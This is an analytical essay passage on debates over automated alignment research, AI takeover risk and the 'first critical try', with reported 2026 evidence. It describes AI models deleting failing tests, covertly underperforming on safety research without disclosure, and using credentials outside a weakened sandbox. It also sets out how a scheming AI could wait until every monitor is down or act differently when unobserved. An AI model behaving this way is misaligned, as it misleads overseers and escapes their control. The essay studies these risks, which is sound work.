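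The plan depends on what Redwood Research calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs to take over the work can be imperfectly aligned and imperfectly wise, as long as they are good enough to make their successors more aligned, wiser and more competent than they are, so that later generations correct the flaws of earlier ones. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but does not know how hard it is to get into. Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable target is AIs that match top human safety experts in ability and judgement. For example, the judgement of Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, would probably be good enough, even though they disagree with other suitable experts by "a huge amount".

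To get the AIs to this level, developers would first rule out anything that makes behavioural tests misleading, above all scheming. They would then build tests of ability and alignment, and improve the AIs until they did well on them, without overfitting to the tests. This second step partly addresses the "garbage-in, garbage-out" problem. Developers would have to show that good work on tasks they can check carries over to tasks they can't, such as deciding on an overall strategy for AI risk. Greenblatt expects this testing to be hard, and "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it.

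If the handoff starts well, Greenblatt gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as a month. This is far more hopeful than anything in the thread under Shlegeris's review. However, Greenblatt says that avoiding scheming is a large fraction of the difficulty, and mostly assumes that somebody has dealt with it separately. The MIRI contributor's complaint about assuming aligned AI at the outset therefore still applies. Greenblatt also thinks a rushed handoff would pose huge risks, and would much prefer to buy more time.

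*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a later and more detailed plan, a rough draft by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. It then keeps building stronger AIs and using them for safety work, pausing when they are capable enough for a handoff in principle. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and leaves some for the AIs to use afterwards. Greenblatt and Larsen write that even under this plan, misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome". They expect real companies to behave much less sensibly, scaling up too quickly and drifting into a handoff without deciding on one.

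They call this Plan C, but they recommend Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that plan, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt and Larsen among its six authors. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, force AI labs to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo, another author, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings.

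This weakens Shlegeris's complaint that the book ignores the most thoughtful plans for automated alignment research. Greenblatt has since helped write a recommendation for a ten-year delay, and the roadmap for a company without such a delay does not promise a high level of safety. Shlegeris need not agree with his colleague, and the plans are still useful if governments refuse to act. But the plans are better evidence that developers should prepare for a rushed handoff than that the book was wrong to ask for a halt.

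### Doing research and taking it over

One commenter under *I enjoyed most of IABIED* expected progress in language models to peter out within a few years, before the models could do research on their own, and an AI winter of at least a couple of decades to follow. This now looks unlikely, given the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

Those results support Shlegeris's expectation that AI would do useful research before it became superintelligent. They are much weaker evidence that AI can finish alignment research, because people had already chosen the problems and stated them precisely. Greenblatt's plan requires AIs to work for the equivalent of years, deciding for themselves what is worth doing.

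Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to solve only part of the problem. AI companies have strong reasons to fix failures that show up quickly, including those that hinder automated capabilities research, and Greenblatt thinks they will probably succeed at making AIs follow instructions on short tasks that are easy to check. The remaining problems would be in long, open-ended work where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

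According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, AIs may be speeding up AI development enormously before they are capable enough to take over alignment research. This could happen if the handoff requires conceptual research that is hard to check and that AIs are comparatively bad at. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect human understanding to limit how much safety work gets done before a handoff, since developers would have to hold the AIs back until people understood the research well enough to trust it. In Greenblatt's labour example, 600,000 AI researchers might then spend much of their two months waiting for review, and could do well under 100,000 labour-years of useful work.

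## Do lessons from weaker AI carry over to AI that could take over?

Alignment research on weaker AI protects people only if its results still hold for AI that could take over. For details of this dispute, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* refers readers to an August 2025 exchange between Yudkowsky and Shlegeris in the comments under MIRI's *The Problem*. They argued about the first critical try, which is the first time a safety method must work on an AI that could take over if the method failed. *The Problem* claimed that many of the problems with superintelligence do not appear in weaker, harmless systems, so developers would have to solve them on this first try with little practice. A commenter objected that this would not follow if AI improved gradually.

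### The dragon

Yudkowsky answered by comparing the problem to raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to defeat your army and burn your city. You can get plenty of experience with the dragon while it is small, but at some point you have to apply that experience to a dragon that will kill you if you have misunderstood it. It doesn't help if the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of a day. Having a hundred dragons with different owners doesn't help either, because the owners still have to get from a group of dragons that can't destroy the city to a group that can. Yudkowsky called this step the "leap of death".

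Shlegeris agreed that no plan can remove all the risk from this step. But he said that Yudkowsky was making a much stronger claim, that the lessons will probably fail to carry over. Two situations can differ only in ways that don't matter. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The analogy shows that there is a step but gives no reason to think it is large.

Another commenter tried to work out when a test provides enough evidence. Crash tests are strong evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are almost exact copies of the ones that engineers crashed. Satellites are harder to test because engineers can put every part in a vacuum chamber but can't remove gravity, and some faults may appear only after years in orbit. Many satellites fail, though many work the first time. The commenter thought superintelligence would be harder to test than either, because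 it would know whether it had a real opportunity to take over. It would be like a satellite that runs very different code in test mode and launch mode, and engineers may only ever test the first.

Developers could stage fake opportunities for an AI to take over and watch what it does, but the commenter doubted that they could make the fakes convincing enough. Shlegeris also thinks the main reason for fear is that developers may see no problem with an AI that is working against them until it is able to win. If the AI isn't working against them, he sees much less reason to expect disaster just when it becomes able to take over. He therefore wants developers to be confident, before their AIs reach that point, that the AIs are not hostile.

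### Which comes first, the wish or the ability?

An AI takes over only if it wants to and is able to. Shlegeris saw no strong argument that AIs will start wanting to take over and become able to do so at about the same level of capability, especially if developers are trying to prevent a takeover. Individual humans, for example, are clever enough to plot against other people but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity.

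If AIs become able to take over long before they want to, developers would have AIs that are much better than people at everything and are not plotting against them. They could use these AIs to work on alignment before building anything more dangerous. Shlegeris acknowledged that such AIs might still be useless for this work, but considered that a separate argument from the one about dragons.

If AIs want to take over long before they are able to, developers can study AIs that plot but can't succeed. They can try a fix, see whether the plotting stops, and try something else if it doesn't. They also have a good chance of catching the plotting, because the AIs are still bad at most things. Shlegeris compared this to breeding dragons for intelligence. If the dragons start plotting long before they are strong enough to take over, the breeders have time to find a better breeding programme.

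In the worst case, both arrive at once, or so close together that developers have no time to use the gap. Crossing a given gap in capability might take years or only a few weeks, so the speed of takeoff matters a great deal. Yudkowsky had granted gradual progress for the sake of argument.

The commenter who made the satellite comparison pointed out that in the second case, where AIs start plotting at a much lower level of capability, developers have longer to experiment, but on AIs that are much less like the one that could take over. Shlegeris can reply that developers can retest each fix on every new generation instead of going straight from the first plotting AI to the last. This makes each step smaller, but there is still a final step to an AI that could take over.

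Another commenter guessed that the two sides disagree about whether it makes sense to separate the wish to take over from the ability to do it. On Yudkowsky's side, scheming by a system that can take over might be a different phenomenon from the mundane scheming that researchers can study in weaker ones. That is possible, but the dragon analogy provides no evidence for this claim about how AI systems develop. Shlegeris said his own arguments were not very robust either, only plausible and unanswered.

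### Twenty-four changes

Yudkowsky next argued that the step is large even if progress is gradual. He imagined 24 things changing between AIs whose failures people survive and AIs whose failures kill them. Twelve of the changes appear earlier in weaker form, and developers notice them. Developers anticipate six more and deliberately produce them to study them. They miss the last six. Two thirds of the solutions they have tested survive these unexpected changes, one third fail, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky thought even this scenario was far too optimistic about how carefully real companies would behave.

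When asked which changes he meant, he mentioned AIs becoming smarter than any individual human, becoming smarter than humanity, writing the next generation of AIs, and gaining options they never had in training. Shlegeris said machine learning doesn't normally have lots of massive discontinuities, so he did not see why there would be two dozen. Another commenter expected such changes to come one at a time if progress was gradual, but thought many AIs might change their minds about joining a coup at the same moment.

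The example also assumes that losing a third of the solutions is fatal. One commenter replied that the remaining two thirds should be plenty, because good safeguards overlap. For example, if several monitors watch an AI for signs of dangerous plans, and developers shut it down when any of them raises an alarm, a hostile AI has to get past every monitor.

In an invented example, six safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all six hold is (2/3)^6, or about 9%, and the chance that at least one holds is 1 − (1/3)^6, or about 99.9%. If all six depend on the same assumption, they hold or fail together, so both chances are about 67%.

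| What safety requires | Independent safeguards | Safeguards that hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| All six hold | 9% | 67% |
| At least four hold | 68% | 67% |
| At least one holds | 99.9% | 67% |

Yudkowsky's conclusion needs something like the 9%, and the reply about overlapping safeguards needs something like the 99.9%. Both figures depend on independence.

Critics on LessWrong have asked whether the argument from 24 changes is an example of the multiple-stage fallacy, which Yudkowsky himself has warned about. The fallacy is to make an outcome look unlikely by splitting it into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Twenty-four steps with a 95% chance each give only a 29% chance overall, and an overall chance of 90% would require about 99.6% for each. Someone could have used the same method to argue that AI would never make attractive pictures, because it would have to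 get hands, birds, colour and composition right separately. Multiplying is correct if every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Developers who have handled 23 changes are probably good at it, so their chance with the last should be better than average. Yudkowsky gives no reason in his example for counting 24 separate changes rather than three or four.

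The 99.9% is just as doubtful, because a scheming AI would choose when to act. Suppose that each safeguard is down a third of the time, independently of the others. All six are then down on one occasion in 729, on average. An AI that acted at a random moment would almost certainly fail, but there is about a 75% chance that all six are down on at least one of a thousand occasions. If the AI can recognise such an occasion, it can wait for it. Safeguards may also share a weakness, such as relying on the AI to behave the same way when it thinks nobody is watching.

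Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Cat-Belling Problems* (2026) about debate, a proposal in which AIs argue for and against a plan for aligning superintelligence and humans judge the arguments. At a conference, he asked Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, how debate could be reliable if the judges tend to make the same mistakes, since adding judges cancels out random errors but not shared ones. When Yudkowsky asked what property the judges would need, other than being unbiased, Irving called it a good question and said he might need to get back to him. The same difficulty applies to overlapping safeguards. They protect much better if they fail for different reasons, and developers would need to show that they do even when an AI is looking for the gaps.

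### Learning something and learning enough

In the exchange, Shlegeris cited an objection Christiano made to Yudkowsky in 2022. Christiano agreed that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought Yudkowsky often blurred this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, which Christiano rejected.

On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where he also rejects the second claim. One of his examples is Mars Observer, a NASA probe that lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was an explosion, after fuel vapours had leaked and built up during 11 months in space. Lessons from earlier probes and tests in vacuum chambers kept the mission from failing sooner, but they were not enough to save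 it. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to be a much bigger change than going from a test chamber into space, partly because researchers understand AI far less well than NASA understood physics. He also compares testing weaker AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that there is a first critical try and that people can learn something before it, but they disagree about how much. A commenter on the essay thought that on Yudkowsky's view, one important difference between the weaker and stronger systems is probably enough to be fatal. Shlegeris must think either that it would take many more differences or that each one is much less likely. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky came up in the discussion, also expects critical tries, but he thinks work with weaker AIs can substantially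 reduce the chance of catastrophe, depending on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. He said the essay did not change his mind about this.

Marks has a good point, because having only one attempt at a problem doesn't mean the odds are bad. Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that failed to save France in 1940. As one commenter noted, Germany also had only one attempt at getting past them, and succeeded.

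The same dispute arose over the book. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier argued that humanity will have more than one chance to align superintelligence if AI progress is continuous. A MIRI employee replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) by comparing the problem to deflecting a newly detected asteroid. Earlier space missions would be highly relevant, but there would still be only one chance, because a miss would kill everyone. The employee agreed that a long period with weaker AI would help, and thought Yudkowsky would call current alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant.

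Collier's answer in the comments was stronger than her original argument. She doubted that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because intelligence may not be enough. Some kinds of biological engineering, for instance, might need many slow experiments, so AIs could far surpass human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity. That would raise the second of Shlegeris's thresholds and let developers learn from much more powerful systems.

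She also saw a dilemma in the story of Sable. If Sable is only a more intense version of today's misbehaving models, lessons from those models should help to contain it. If it is something new, the book depends on a sudden jump. The blogger Scott Alexander had also complained to Yudkowsky about this part of the story. Judging from a footnote in Shlegeris's review, Alexander thought it hugely unrealistic that running Sable on many more chips would improve it so quickly. One of the book's defenders answered Collier that Sable has the same general abilities as before, only more of them. That is reasonable, since a boiler that is safe at one pressure can burst at twice the pressure without anything new happening inside it. But it also supports Collier's point, because engineers can learn about the boiler at lower pressures.

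### Shlegeris's test and the evidence from 2026

Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that current techniques were already failing, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests its code failed. This is reward hacking, in which an AI scores well in training in ways its developers did not want. Yudkowsky asked how many new failures it would take before Shlegeris expected another.

Shlegeris thought reward hacking was a poor example of a surprise, since many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted it years earlier. He expected that if developers found fixes that worked well and then scaled up slowly, the fixes would probably survive another tenfold increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better methods. He named two stranger discoveries as the kind of thing that could change his mind. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such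 as writing insecure code, makes it malicious more generally. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. If something this weird appeared at every tenfold increase, and weaker models did not show it even when researchers went back and looked, he would start to expect more surprises at every further increase. But he thought researchers could have found most such phenomena in much weaker models.

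Yudkowsky replied that what researchers could have found is irrelevant, because people die from what researchers actually miss. But Shlegeris was asking a different question, which was whether careful developers could learn enough from weaker systems. He expected real AI companies to be "wildly more reckless" than such developers. Yudkowsky's point is the better guide to what will happen if nothing changes, but it doesn't show that careful work would fail.

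*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports a result that partly meets Shlegeris's condition. On matched coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse. OpenAI looked for the same failure in the earlier, weaker GPT-5.6 Sol and found essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

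This is one failure and one comparison between two models, while Shlegeris asked for a pattern across several large increases in compute. He could also point out that OpenAI caught the problem in a system that people could survive and study, which is how iterative safety is supposed to work. Yudkowsky could answer that the failure was new, that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it, and that it affected the research meant to make later systems safe. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, so it is weak evidence of any wish to take over. It does show that monitors can miss a model's covert failures, although Shlegeris had claimed only that developers have a good chance of catching plots by AIs much worse than people at most things.

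Anthropic's results look better for him. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. If the newer model has really learned to respect such limits, developers have greatly reduced a serious problem while continuing to improve their systems.

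However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Yudkowsky could therefore read the 3.1% as a result from the satellite's test mode. The figure would be more reassuring if it were just as low in scenarios where the model voiced no suspicion, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

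It also matters whether developers predict failures or only repair them. OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles only after this failure had appeared. A company that fixes one failure after another has shown that it can repair its systems, but on the first critical try it would have to prevent the failure. A record of predicting and preventing new failures would be much better evidence for Shlegeris's view.

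A LessWrong commenter has suggested approaching the question more directly by imagining that researchers could experiment only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had to find methods that would prevent the serious failures of a 2026 model. If up to five years of such work produced nothing that helped, the commenter would have almost no hope of aligning superintelligence on the first try. Success would be encouraging, but it would only show that lessons carry over between models that cannot take over.
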